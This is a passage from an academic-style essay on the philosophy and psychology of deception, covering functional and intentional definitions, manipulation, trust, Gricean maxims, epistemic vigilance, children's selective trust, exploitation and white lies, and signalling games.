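Under their own definition, a behaviour, bodily feature or utterance is deceptive if it actually misinforms and its function is either to misinform or to keep a particular piece of information from another creature. Something can be deceptive without being a signal. Some passion flowers have structures that look like the eggs of *Heliconius* butterflies, which avoid plants that seem to have eggs on them already.

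Artiga and Paternotte use "function" to mean the effect that explains why something exists. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. A screwdriver gets its function from a designer who intended it to turn screws. The firefly's flash gets its function from natural selection. Some ancestors of today's *Photuris* females happened to flash in a way that *Photinus* males mistook for their own females. They ate more males and left more offspring that flashed in the same way. The flash persists because it misleads males, so misleading them is its function, even though no firefly intended it.

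Human deception also fits, because an intention can give an utterance its function. Pavel says "Pinsk" to make Trofim believe "Minsk", so the double bluff is deceptive on this definition. Steffi's remarks have no such function. Artiga and Paternotte make the same distinction among capuchin monkeys. A capuchin that wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms its group by calling, but alarm calls exist because they have often been accurate. Low-ranking capuchins also call when there is no predator, which distracts higher-ranking ones and gives the callers a chance at the food. To count only the second kind of false alarm as deceptive, we have to consider the function of calling in that situation, rather than the function of the call in general. The definition doesn't specify how finely to divide behaviour in this way.

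Basing functions on history has the odd consequence that the first *Photuris* female to produce the borrowed pattern, through some mutation, was not deceiving the male she attracted. She ate him just as her descendants eat their visitors, but her flash did not yet exist because it misled anyone. Artiga and Paternotte accept this kind of result. If a mutation suddenly made part of a population misuse a signal, they would compare it to a collective error. They also answer the worry that victims learn to detect tricks too quickly for any trick to acquire a function. They argue that recent selection is enough and that a trick need not spread to a whole species. For example, only some male scorpionflies imitate females and collect the insects that other males offer when courting, but this behavior is clearly an adaptation.

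A person's behavior can acquire a function within one lifetime. On the philosopher Justin Garson's theory, something can acquire a function when one of its effects makes it outlast its competitors. People keep doing what works, often without knowing why, and they copy the manner of successful people. The trader's pause outlasted his other habits because sales followed it. If those sales came because customers misread the pause, its function is to mislead, and he deceives every customer who misreads it.

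But the pause might work for another reason. Silence makes some people uncomfortable, and they may pay to end it. Then the trader profits from their discomfort and deceives no one. He could find out why the pause works by posting a notice that everyone pays the same price and seeing whether pausing still helps. Without such a test, neither he nor his customers can tell whether he is deceiving them. An advocate of the traditional definition will find this hard to accept, and will say that the trader only misleads people. But the functional definition explains why a customer who learned that the price was fixed might feel tricked, while Paul wouldn't if he learned that Steffi had got the date wrong.

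### What a speaker should have noticed

The customer might also complain that the trader should have noticed what he was doing. Shiffrin (2019), in *Learning About Deception From Lawyers*, argues that philosophers should pay attention to negligent deception, which several areas of law already regulate. She thinks it can be wrong even when deceiving someone about the same thing on purpose would be permissible. For instance, a man planning a surprise party for his wife at a restaurant may tell her that it is closed on Friday. If he mistakenly tells her the same thing another week because he didn't bother to check, and she cancels her mother's birthday dinner, she has good reason to be annoyed.

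An account of negligent deception must distinguish it from ordinary misunderstanding. Shiffrin suggests looking at how people in different relationships depend on one another for knowledge, and when that dependence makes one person responsible for what another believes. If Steffi is a fellow student passing on news, Paul has misunderstood her. But if she runs the lecture series and wrote the poster, she should have realised that people would think of C. S. Lewis, and Paul could say with some justice that she had deceived him.

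Sellers and buyers may have a relationship of this kind. Shiffrin's paper on deceptive advertising, announced in *New paper on deceptive advertising from Seana Shiffrin* (2015), defends the legal practice of holding advertisers responsible for some of their customers' mistakes. She considers the practice an attractive form of social cooperation and replies to worries that it is paternalistic or restricts free speech.

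This approach makes deception partly a moral notion, since we can't tell whether Steffi deceived Paul until we know what she owed him. Lawyers may also use the word more broadly than other people do. A regulator who calls an advertisement deceptive wants to stop it from misleading buyers, and may not need to show that anyone meant to deceive them.

The table shows the result of applying each standard to the three cases and to Steffi's remark about Lewis, assuming that Trofim falls for the double bluff and that the trader's pause works by misleading customers.

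| Case | Intention | Function | Effect alone | Intention or negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firefly's flash | Not deception | Deception | Deception, if fireflies can have false beliefs | Not deception |
| Pavel's true answer | Deception | Deception | Deception | Deception |
| The trader's pause | Not deception | Deception | Deception | Deception if he should have noticed |
| Steffi's ambiguous remark | Not deception | Not deception | Deception | Deception if she should have foreseen the confusion |

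### Changing what the other person can do

All these definitions concern the victim's beliefs or information. *An enactivist account of the dynamics of lying* (Kronsted, Gallagher and colleagues, 2023) instead describes lying in terms of action. Enactivists explain thinking as skilled engagement with the world rather than the building of inner representations of it. They have written mostly about honest, cooperative communication. Lying is a problem for them because a liar seems to need to represent a situation that doesn't exist and then plant that representation in someone else's mind.

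Kronsted and colleagues replace the planted representation with a change in affordances, the possibilities for action that a situation offers someone. A chair, for example, affords sitting. On their account, liars manipulate social interactions, over the short and long term, so that other people have access to different affordances than they would have had without the lie. When the fraudulent caller rang the pensioner, her online banking became a way to rescue her savings, and hanging up seemed reckless. She was still physically able to hang up, so "access" to an affordance must mean more than the physical ability to act on it.

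This account handles the case of the supposed concert pianist well. The stranger never acted on the lie, but it changed what he could do, since he could now ask about concerts or for advice on buying a piano.

However, true statements also change what people can do. Someone who learns that the ice is thin no longer treats the lake as a shortcut. Kronsted and colleagues begin with a generally agreed definition of lying and then explain how lying works, so they don't need affordances to distinguish lies from truths. But it would be hard to define deception by affordances alone. The *Photinus* male flies down to mate, but he can't mate with a *Photuris* female. To say what is wrong with the opportunity the flash seems to offer him, we have to say that it isn't real, which brings back the idea of falsehood.

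The chapter *lying as second person engagement* accepts that lying is complex and relies on invoking and betraying trust at the same time, but denies that a liar has to study the victim's mind as an outside observer would. Someone lying face to face can respond to a doubtful look as quickly as an honest speaker would, without working out a theory of what the listener believes.

### Deception and manipulation

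Manipulation is influencing someone by means other than giving good reasons or using force. Cohen argues that it only partly overlaps with deception. Some philosophers disagree because they think that all deception is manipulation. Others think that all manipulation is deception, because manipulators hide their intentions.

Some manipulators hide nothing. In one of Cohen's examples, a mother objects to a trivial decision that is none of her business by reminding her daughter how hard it was to raise her. The daughter sees what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. The philosopher Radim Bělohrad would reply that such open pressure is coercion, not manipulation. Cohen answers with the example of the attractive sales representatives whom drug companies send to doctors. The doctors know why the representatives are there, but the visits still affect what they prescribe, and it would be absurd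 to say that anyone had forced them.

In Cohen's view, a manipulator can also conceal an intention without deceiving anyone. Nicole needs a shelf and is about to buy one when she thinks of her neighbour Isaac, a proud carpenter who has felt worthless since his stroke. She asks him for help, and he is delighted. As she expected, he thinks she came because she needed help, but her real aim was to help him. The traditional definition therefore seems to make her a deceiver. Cohen disagrees because he thinks concealment deceives people only when they are entitled to the information, and neighbours don't have to explain their motives to one another. That seems right about neighbours, but it means that Cohen's account of deception, like Shiffrin's, depends on a prior account of what people owe one another.

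Cohen (2017), in *Manipulation and Deception*, had already distinguished deception from manipulation by what goes wrong in the victim's thinking. Deception gives a person's judgement false information, while manipulation makes the judgement itself work badly. Suppose a company makes its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think the pills are stronger than a rival's otherwise identical orange ones. Cohen calls this manipulation without deception, because pills have to be some colour and a colour can't be true or false. Under both the traditional and functional definitions it would be deception, since the company chose the colour to produce a false belief.

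Double bluffs are difficult for this explanation because the information is true. In 2017 Cohen generally classed misleading people with truths as manipulation, but he allowed that some double bluffs are deceptions, without working out which. In the later article he calls double bluffing a clear example of deceit that is also manipulative. This describes Pavel better, who has to work out how Trofim's distrust will affect his reasoning and then uses that distrust to give him a false belief.

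Cohen changed his mind about plain lies too. In 2017 he favoured treating deception as one kind of manipulation, but he later offered a possible counterexample. A passer-by asks Smith, who is in a bad mood, whether the street leads to the market. Smith knows, but he says "No clue!" to avoid a conversation. He has deceived her, but he has hardly given her a thought, and Cohen thinks that manipulators characteristically play with their victims' minds. He admits that this is suggestive, not a proof. If manipulation has to be intentional and deception doesn't, the trader also deceives his customers without manipulating them.

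### Which definition the exploitation account needs

The five conditions for making use of someone's agency mention what the deceiver wants and arranges, which suggests the traditional definition. The fool's errand fits it, since the master intends the false belief as a means of getting the novice to search.

The trader intends his customers to buy, but he doesn't intend them to think that he has worked out a special price. They buy because they think he has, and would keep haggling if they knew he hadn't. He gets their money through their own reasoning and choices, just as he would if he had practised the frown to mislead them.

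A definition based on effects alone would count lucky accidents as deception. Suppose Steffi makes an ambiguous announcement, and Paul comes into town mistakenly expecting to hear about C. S. Lewis. He runs into her and buys her lunch. She wanted lunch and got it because of the mistake she caused, but only by luck. If she had planned the confusion to get lunch, she would have made use of him. The same would be true if she had a habit of making ambiguous announcements that had lasted because people kept buying her lunch.

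The exploitation account therefore has to say that the deceiver intends the dupe to act in a certain way, and gets them to do so through behaviour whose function is to mislead, whether or not the deceiver intends it to mislead. The account also requires the deceiver to have arranged how the situation looks. That condition must then also cover habits that persist because of how they make the situation look.

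Some people will think this stretches the idea of shared agency too far, because Enfield's components of agency include anticipating how others will react, and the trader has not anticipated how his customers will interpret the pause. One could restrict the account to deceivers who know what they are doing, as Umbres's pranksters all do. But then the trader would start making use of his customers only once he carried on after someone told him about the pause, although he would be getting their money in the same way as before.

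The account doesn't require the deceiver to manipulate anyone in Cohen's sense. Smith wants the passer-by to move on, and she does because of his lie. He has used her decision while paying her almost no attention.

The firefly's victim is different because he does not act for reasons. Suppose a biologist lures *Photinus* males with a torch that copies the female's flash. Unlike the firefly, the biologist intends to mislead them. But the males still can't ask for reasons or answer for what they do, so the biologist exploits a reflex rather than their agency in the sense that Umbres's account requires.

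## Trust and cooperation as the things a deceiver exploits

A biologist who lures fireflies with a torch needs to know only how the males respond to a flash. Someone who deceives people can also exploit their trust and willingness to cooperate, as a master builder does when he sends an apprentice on a fool's errand.

### Trust and reliance

People can rely on someone without trusting them. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier gives the example of Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock. If Kant had slept in one morning, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down. For Baier, trust is reliance on another person's good will. Someone who trusts another person gives them the power to do harm, confident that they won't use it.

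The philosopher Richard Holton objected in 1994 that relying on someone's good will can't be enough for trust, since a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting her. He argued that people who trust someone are ready to feel betrayed if that person fails them. He also thought that people can decide to trust. For example, a student in a drama class who closes her eyes and lets herself fall can choose to rely on the others to catch her without being sure that they will.

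Trust is relying on someone and expecting that your reliance, or their obligations, will influence how they act. Some deceptions don't exploit trust. Suppose a thief watches a warehouse and learns when the guard makes his rounds and that the old boiler knocks when it starts up. The thief later forces the door while an accomplice imitates the knocking by hitting a pipe. The guard thinks the noise is the boiler and continues his round.

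The thief used the guard's agency, because he needed the guard to keep walking and gave him a false reason to do it. But the guard has never heard of the thief, so he can't have trusted him. He relied on the boiler to sound the way it usually does. When he learns the truth, he may feel angry or foolish, but the thief hasn't betrayed him.

The thief could instead have spent the fortnight bringing the guard coffee, and then asked him to leave the bay unlocked for a late delivery. The guard would have done this as a favour and expected the thief not to abuse it. The warehouse would have lost the same goods, but the guard would also have lost someone he took for a friend, and he might have refused the next driver who asked.

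A deceiver can exploit the victim's trust in somebody else, as happened to the pensioner who moved her savings. She had never met the caller, but she trusted her bank, which had dealt honestly with her for years. The caller used that trust by pretending to speak for the bank. The deception may later harm the bank's real staff too, if she hangs up on them.

Psychologists often use a broader notion of trust. *Trusting Wisely*, a study of how young children learn whether a partner is trustworthy, starts from the idea that trust requires a "willingness to accept vulnerability". By this standard too, the pensioner trusted someone, but the guard did not trust the thief, because the guard never agreed to depend on him.

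### What listeners assume about speakers

A lie told in conversation also relies on the way people understand one another. In the 1970s the philosopher Paul Grice proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to follow a cooperative principle by contributing what the purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. His four groups of maxims say that speakers should give as much information as the listener needs and no more (quantity), say only what they believe and have evidence for (quality), be relevant (relation) and be clear (manner).

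Listeners use these expectations to infer things a speaker hasn't stated. In one of Grice's examples, a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The driver concludes that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be no help. If the passer-by knows it closed an hour ago, she has misled him with a true sentence.

Grice distinguished breaking a maxim openly from breaking it quietly. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour expects the listener to notice that it isn't true and look for another meaning. A liar breaks the maxim of quality and hopes nobody notices. The lie works because the listener assumes the speaker is following the maxim.

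A listener may supply most of the reasoning that leads him to a false belief. Sperber and colleagues adapt another of Grice's examples, in which Andy says that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days, and Barbara replies that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy assumes her remark is relevant to his, looks for a connection, and concludes that she thinks Steve may have a girlfriend there. If Barbara knows that Steve goes to New York to see his dentist, her true statement has led Andy to a false conclusion through his own competent reasoning.

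Even young children value informative speakers. In an experiment in *The Quantity‐Competence Presumption*, one character made statements that had to be true but told the children nothing, while another made informative statements that the children could not check. The children preferred to learn new words from the informative character, on some measures by the age of four and on all by five. This preference is usually sensible, since a speaker who is never informative is a poor teacher, but it also favours a liar who supplies plenty of detail.

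A listener can understand a speaker without believing them. Sperber and colleagues argue that understanding takes only a tentative "stance of trust", in which the listener works out what the speaker would be telling them if they accepted it. The listener can then reject it. A detective who suspects an alibi is false still has to understand it before she can check it.

Pavel's double bluff complicates the claim that deceivers depend on seeming cooperative, since it works only if Trofim expects him to break the maxim of quality. But Pavel still needs Trofim to take "Pinsk" as an answer to the question. Deceivers who use language need listeners to try to interpret them, but they don't always need to seem honest.

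The wording of a falsehood also affects whether listeners accept it. If the fraudulent caller asks, "Which of your accounts did the hacker get into first?", he presupposes that there was a hacker, and the pensioner may start thinking about her accounts before she questions whether there was one. *Presupposition, assertion, and epistemic vigilance across development* (Giunta, Roccaforte and colleagues, 2026) found that people of all the ages studied were more likely to accept a false statement when it was presupposed. For one kind of presupposition, the effect was especially strong in ten-year-olds.

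### Checking the speaker and the story

Listeners have some protection against deception. The theory of epistemic vigilance starts from a conflict of interest between listeners, who normally want true and relevant information, and speakers, who want to have some effect on their listeners and may achieve it just as well with a falsehood. Without any defence against this, listeners would often be worse off for listening. Because people communicate so much, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners adjust their trust well enough for communication to benefit both sides on average.

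They compare this to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust each other not to collide, but they also track where others are going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when somebody looks aggressive or distracted. Vigilance in this sense is the opposite of blind trust, and a person can be trusting and vigilant at once.

One set of checks concerns the source. A reliable informant must have real information (competence) and want to share it (benevolence). Both can vary with the subject and the situation. You might generally believe Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Judging people this carefully takes effort, so listeners often fall back on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged the trustworthiness of faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their judgements correlated at 0.73 with those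 made without a time limit. This shows that people form such impressions quickly, but not that they are accurate.

The other checks concern the content. To understand what someone says, a listener brings to mind related beliefs, and may notice that the new information contradicts them. The listener's response depends on how confident they are in the old beliefs and in the new information. If a drunk in the street reports a white elephant round the corner, the listener dismisses it. If Gil looks about 22 but says he is 29, the listener changes their mind about his age. The decision is harder if Lucy, whom the listener trusts, says that Gil is 22, and the listener had thought he was a doctor. Doctors train for years, so the listener has to work out whether Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor.

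These checks compare a story with what the listener already believes, so a deceiver who knows those beliefs can make the story fit them. The pensioner knows that hackers exist and that banks sometimes ring their customers. If the caller also knows her name and her last few purchases, he may pass as a competent source.

Seeming respectable can help a deceiver both by making people believe him and by making them less likely to notice what is wrong with his argument. *Beware of vested interests* describes an experiment in which participants judged whether conclusions followed from a survey of a fictitious town. They were better at spotting an unjustified conclusion when it came from a corrupt politician than when it came from a highly regarded member of the community. The source made no significant difference when the conclusion was justified.

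### How children decide whom to believe

Children develop these checks gradually. Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred information from a kind speaker to that from a malevolent one. Children first showed that they understood a liar's statements to be false at four. At around the same age, they began to recognise a lie after hearing that the speaker meant to deceive them, and they improved at this over the next two years.

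A listener who can recognise a liar can still be misled by honest people whom a liar has fooled. If the pensioner's sister believes the caller and passes on his warning, the pensioner will detect no dishonesty in her, so she needs to know whether her sister is easily taken in.

The Comparative Minds Research Group's *Trusting the vigilant* (2026) summarises a study of how children decide whom to trust. Diana Mazzarella, Marie Aguirre, Thomas Castelain and Nausicaa Pouscoulous gave children aged four to seven two sets of three tasks. The first set measured how far the children trusted dishonest informants described as liars, as having antisocial intentions, or as simply mean. In the second set, the children watched vigilant and gullible informants respond to a dishonest source, and the researchers measured which kind the children then trusted.

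The children became better at resisting dishonest informants between the ages of four and seven. They were less likely to trust informants described as lying or as having antisocial intentions than those described only as mean, which suggests that they were not just avoiding unpleasant people. From the age of four to five, they could also judge a go-between by how that person had treated a liar, and were more likely to trust one who had been vigilant than one who had been gullible.

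Choosing between two informants is easier than refusing an adult who wants something. *The impact of information accuracy on the selective trust of children* reports an experiment, conducted with parental consent, in which a man gave children either accurate or inaccurate information and researchers recorded whether the children would leave with him.

Among the three- and four-year-olds, 7 of 15 left with him when he had been accurate and 11 of 15 when he had not. Among the five- and six-year-olds, 4 of 15 left with him when he had been accurate and 1 of 15 when he had not. Differences of three or four children in groups this small could easily be chance, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether his accuracy mattered. The effect of age is much clearer, with 18 of the 30 younger children leaving with him compared to 5 of the 30 older ones.

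One explanation for the change is that older children spend more time with other children. *Epistemology for Beginners* suggests that peers are more likely than caregivers to deceive a child harmfully, so trusting everyone becomes a worse policy as children grow more independent. Because children can choose their friends but not their parents, they also have a reason to remember who has misled them.

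### Are people gullible?

Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants sentences about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal later tended to remember false sentences as true. Psychologists took this as support for the view that people believe whatever they hear until they have a reason to reconsider. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody in the experiment had any reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a later study in which automatic acceptance disappeared when participants read sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father".

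Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the article on epistemic vigilance, goes further in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), arguing that people tend to resist new ideas and that changing their minds takes well-established trust, proven expertise and good arguments. He thinks much propaganda and advertising fails because its audience has none of these reasons to believe it.

Mercier opens the book with a story that seems to count against his own argument. When he was a student, a respectable-looking man approached him, claiming to be a doctor who had lost his wallet and urgently needed a cab. The man gave him a business card and promised that his secretary would send the money back. Mercier gave him twenty euros, but there was no such doctor. He compares the man to Samuel Thompson, the first person to be called a con man, who worked in New York and Philadelphia around 1850. Thompson greeted strangers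 as if he knew them, complained that people no longer trusted one another, and bet that they wouldn't trust him with their watches. Some handed them over to avoid offending a man who seemed to be an acquaintance of their own class.

Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* accepts that people are not generally gullible but rejects Mercier's conclusion that deception is fairly rare and ineffective. Thompson and the fake doctor succeeded because people are reluctant to challenge social conventions, which exist in every society. People also accept claims that fit what they already think, and more readily believe those who seem powerful or knowledgeable. The review suggests that vigilance may even have made deception more elaborate. It cites the anthropologist Manvir Singh's theory that shamans developed increasingly dramatic performances as they competed to convince audiences that they had supernatural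 powers.

The reviewer is right that the fake doctor met none of Mercier's conditions for persuading people. But he asked for only twenty euros, and Mercier could reply that such a small request isn't worth checking carefully. Neither writer counts how often people deceive each other, so their examples can't show how common successful deception is.

Thompson's trick also complicates the idea that deceivers exploit trust. Mercier thinks some of Thompson's victims may not have fully trusted him but handed over their watches to avoid a scene. If so, he exploited their manners, because they preferred risking a watch to calling a possible acquaintance a thief.

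The philosopher Joseph Shieber raises a more basic objection in *An Idle and Most False Imposition*. He agrees that people are vigilant but denies that their vigilance is epistemic, meaning reliably responsive to truth or evidence. In lie-detection experiments, average accuracy has rarely exceeded 60%, when guessing would give 50%. Customs officials and police officers have proved unreliable too, and adults do no better when the liars are children. People are also poor judges of competence. In one study, adults and children judged politicians' competence from photographs, and their judgments predicted who had won elections over 70% of the time, even though faces don't indicate intelligence.

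Shieber thinks such inaccurate vigilance would not be worth the effort if its purpose were to find the truth. He proposes that people mainly watch for threats to their social status, and calls this "Machiavellian vigilance". As evidence, he notes that people are often more eager to talk than to listen, which would be odd if they mainly wanted information from conversation. His theory fits Thompson's victims well, who risked their watches to protect their standing.

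But lie detection experiments mostly test whether people can tell a lie from how the speaker looks and sounds. Sperber and colleagues already accept that this is difficult, and place more weight on the speaker's record and motives and on whether the story makes sense. Shieber answers that reputations are often undeserved, and that people repeat them without any way of checking them. This weakens one of the checks, but it doesn't show that people ignore evidence when they have it. His argument that checking takes too much effort is also open to question, because a poor check can be worth making if enough people are lying.

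### How many false calls people can afford to answer

Suppose a helper gains 4 by answering a call for help when the need is real, perhaps because the caller will return the favour, and loses 6 when the caller is faking. Ignoring a call brings no gain or loss. If a fraction *p* of calls are fake, the average result of answering is 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*. On average, then, answering is better than ignoring calls only when fewer than 40% of them are fake.

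Now suppose that helpers can check callers with 60% accuracy, about the best average in the experiments Shieber describes. They accept 60% of real calls and 40% of fake ones. The table shows the total result for 100 calls, assuming checking takes no time or effort.

| Fake calls out of 100 | Helping every caller | Helping only callers who pass the check |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | +300 | +192 |
| 30 | +100 | +96 |
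| 40 | 0 | +48 |
| 50 | −100 | 0 |
| 60 | −200 | −48 |

When few calls are fake, helpers do better without the check, because it makes them turn away people in real need. Once about 31% of calls are fake, the check starts to help overall, and it raises the proportion of fake calls that helpers can tolerate from 40% to 50%. This supports the comparison with the crowded street, where people are more attentive when they have reason to be. It also answers part of Shieber's argument, since even a check that is wrong two times in five can sometimes be worth using.

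The same sums show why deception depends on honesty. Without the check, 60 real calls can support fewer than 40 fake ones. If more people fake, a sensible helper stops answering, and neither the fakers nor those in real need get help. Each faker benefits from other people's honest calls and has little reason to worry that one more fake will end the practice.

How many fake calls a helper can tolerate depends on the stakes. If answering a real call brings a benefit of *b* and answering a fake one brings a loss of *c*, helping is worthwhile on average while the proportion of fakes is below *b*/(*b* + *c*). With a benefit of 4 and a loss of 96, that limit is only 4%. This is one reason to check a request to move your savings more carefully than a request for cab fare.

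The calculation assumes that helpers know how many calls are fake and treat all callers alike, but neither is generally true. Vervet and rhesus monkeys stop acting on alarm calls from an individual that has repeatedly given false alarms, but still respond to calls from others. A human liar can escape such a record by approaching strangers, as Thompson did. And the first victims of a new fraud can't know how common it is. So a single deception can succeed even among people who lie most of the time, if the victim doesn't know that they do. But when people can learn from experience, a type of deception depends on general honesty to keep succeeding.

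Responding to every deception by trusting less would be a mistake. In *In Trust We Trust*, Levy (2022) considers hoax articles submitted to academic journals and a faked identity on social media. He argues that people in such settings should not become less trusting, because much of their knowledge depends on trust and trying to reduce that trust might destroy it. With the figures above, someone who ignores all 100 calls because 10 are fake avoids a loss of 60 but gives up a gain of 360.

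### Where distrust is the norm

The villagers of Sateni, whom Umbres describes in *Living with Distrust*, have gone much further in this direction. They are wary of almost everyone outside their families and other close relationships, but within those relationships they may make considerable sacrifices to help one another. In terms of the calculation, a villager might expect hardly any false calls from a brother and many from a neighbour.

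This caution means losing some of the benefits of cooperation. Two households that share a building have to trust each other to look after it, but they no longer need that trust if they divide the bricks and leave. Taking the building apart may be reasonable if they expect to be cheated, even if both households would have been better off keeping it.

Deceivers have to adapt to such a place. The villagers' elaborate pranks on one another resemble Singh's account of shamans, in which a sceptical audience leads performers to put on a better show. A deceiver could also start by convincing someone the dupe trusts, such as a cousin.

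A deceiver can also exploit distrust. Someone who expects the neighbours to cheat will readily believe a rumour that they are planning to, and may break off an agreement that would have benefited both sides. The person who started the rumour can then take the neighbours' place. This is Pavel's method on a larger scale, and it works better in a village where people already distrust each other.

People who expect falsehoods don't always resent them. Shilling and Mellor (2015), in *For a Sociology of Deceit*, point out that small lies about height and age are common and accepted on dating sites, though a major deception can still anger people and end the relationship. If everyone adds a few centimetres and every reader subtracts them, nobody gains much by lying, but a man who gives his true height will seem shorter than he is. Shilling and Mellor also draw on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who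 observed that deceit can break up relationships that depend on trust, but can also unite the people who take part in it, as in a secret society.

The study of Sateni covers a single village, so it can't establish whether general distrust makes deception less common. But it shows that people who distrust most of those around them can still trust their relatives and friends, and a deceiver can exploit that trust.

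## Whether all deception is exploitation

A husband tells his wife that they are having a quiet dinner at her sister's house, where forty friends are waiting to celebrate her birthday. He relies on her trust, just as the warehouse thief relied on the trust he had won by bringing the guard coffee for two weeks. Most people would say that the thief exploited the guard, but not that the husband exploited his wife. Exploitation in the moral sense means gaining by unfair advantage, and philosophers disagree about what makes an advantage unfair.

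### What makes an advantage unfair

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), a seller charges a hiker lost in the desert $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker would die without the water, so buying it leaves her better off. She also gets most of the benefit. If she values her life at $1 million, she gains $999,000 from the sale and the seller gains about $1,000. Under a rule that both should gain equally, the hiker would be the exploiter.

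Alan Wertheimer argued that the terms of the exchange make exploitation unfair. He compared the price with what the goods would sell for in a hypothetical competitive market, where both sides have the same information and neither is under undue pressure. Critics think these conditions are too strict because many acceptable sales don't meet them. Someone who forgot to bring lunch will pay more for a sandwich, and universities can charge for teaching because students don't yet know what they will learn. But a gap in information is much harder to defend when the seller created it by deceiving the buyer. Wertheimer's account therefore explains well why fraudulent sales are exploitative. It is less helpful when someone is tricked into a fool's errand, because there is no price to compare.

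Joel Feinberg noted that an exploiter can use a person's good traits, such as generosity, as well as their weaknesses. He also thought that exploitation could be wrong without harming anyone. Vrousalis (2017), in *Exploitation*, credits him with defending the view that people can be exploited with their free and informed consent. In Vrousalis's example, Charlotte loves Werther and gives away her livelihood to impress him. Werther feels nothing for her but enjoys the attention and keeps the gifts. Feinberg's account fits confidence tricks, because the trickster profits from the victim's kindness or good manners.

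In *How exploiters dominate* (2019), Vrousalis bases exploitation on domination. He describes a man who finds someone at the bottom of a pit and offers to pull her out if she will work for him for $2 a day for the rest of her life. She accepts, and is better off than if he had walked past. Vrousalis objects that the man turns his power over her into her reason for serving him, and enriches himself by doing so. A doctor also has power over a patient, but the patient normally takes the medicine because it will help.

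Most deceptions fit the domination account badly. The pensioner moved her savings to protect them from a hacker. She did not know that the caller had any power over her, so his power can't have been her reason, as the gunman's power was the cashier's reason for opening the till. The account could cover her case if the caller had threatened to freeze her savings, because she would then have been acting on a power she believed he had. Vrousalis also distinguishes exploitation from theft, which is always involuntary and usually benefits one side at the other's expense. Fraud is closer to theft in the second respect. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives con artists' treatment of elderly people as an ordinary example of exploitation.

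All three accounts allow that someone may agree to an exploitative arrangement and gain from it. Vrousalis illustrates this with two people, A and B, who live off common land. The numbers are units of goods.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both use the common land | 5 | 5 |
| A encloses the land and hires B on harsh terms | 100 | 6 |
| A encloses the land and they share the proceeds equally | 53 | 53 |

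Under the harsh contract, B has 1 more than before the enclosure but 47 less than under equal sharing, so whether B gains or loses depends on what we compare the contract with. Whether deception harms someone who ends up better off than before also depends on the comparison we choose.

On Benjamin Ferguson's account, A exploits B only if A gains unfairly from B and either believes that the gain wrongs B or is negligent in not believing it. The market trader who has never noticed his own misleading pause may therefore deceive his customers without exploiting them.

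### White lies, placebos and a party

People often deceive others for the good of the person deceived. In an example from Birch (2019), *Altruistic Deception*, a student asks whether their essay is the worst in the class, and the teacher says it isn't, although it is. If the teacher only wants to spare the student's feelings, it is hard to find any gain to the teacher that could be unfair. Counting the teacher's satisfaction at having been kind would mean that every kind act benefits the person who does it, so requiring a gain would exclude almost nothing.

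As Birch points out, people also tell white lies to avoid an awkward conversation. Suppose the teacher reassures the student in order to get home sooner, and the student therefore doesn't revise the essay and fails the course. The lie saves the teacher half an hour but harms the student, so it begins to look like exploitation, even though the teacher's words are the same.

Whether a placebo is exploitative can also depend on its price. A doctor gives sugar pills to a patient who sleeps badly and tells him they are a mild sedative. The patient takes one every night and sleeps better. The doctor needs the patient to choose to take the pills, and he might not if he knew what they were. By Wertheimer's test, this is not unfair if the pills cost what sugar costs. If the doctor charges $80 for them, the patient pays a price he would never have paid had he known what the doctor knew.

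The surprise party takes more planning, but the wife gets the party. Her husband may enjoy her delight, but he doesn't take this enjoyment from her.

In *White Lies*, Erat and Gneezy (2012) distinguish two kinds of lies that help the listener. An "altruistic" white lie leaves the liar worse off, while a "Pareto" white lie benefits both people. The term "Pareto" comes from economics, where a Pareto improvement helps someone and hurts nobody. Artiga and Paternotte use Erat and Gneezy's full classification, which also includes "black" lies that harm the listener.

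| | Liar gains | Liar loses |
|---|---|---|
| Listener gains | Pareto white lie: a teacher reassures a student and avoids a scene | Altruistic white lie: a hungry man says he has eaten, so that his friend will take the last sandwich |
| Listener loses | Selfish black lie: a caller pretends to be from the bank | Spiteful black lie: a man gives up a day's pay to send a rival to a job interview that doesn't exist |

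The false bank call is clearly exploitative. The man who invents the interview treats his rival badly but doesn't exploit him, because he gets nothing out of it. The hungry man gains nothing either. The teacher's lie may or may not be exploitative, because people can exploit someone who gains from the arrangement.

### A game with a sender and a receiver

The philosopher Brian Skyrms made the deceiver's gain and the victim's loss part of a formal account of deception. He used sender–receiver games, which David Lewis introduced in 1969. In these games, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal to a receiver, who sees only the signal and chooses an act. The state and the act together determine what each of them gets.

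In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Peter Lewis illustrate one of Skyrms's games with a story about an imaginary species. Its females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, in equal numbers. A male can't see which type he has met. The female signals, and he chooses where to mate. In each cell below, the first number is the female's payoff and the second is the male's.

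| Type of female | On land | In water | On the beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that terrestrial and amphibious females give the same signal and aquatic females give a different one. A male who gets the shared signal is equally likely to have met either type. His expected payoff is 5 on land, 5 in the water and 8 on the beach, so he chooses the beach. If the female is amphibious, she gets 10 instead of the 2 she would have got if he had known her type. He gets 8, but could have got 10 in the water.

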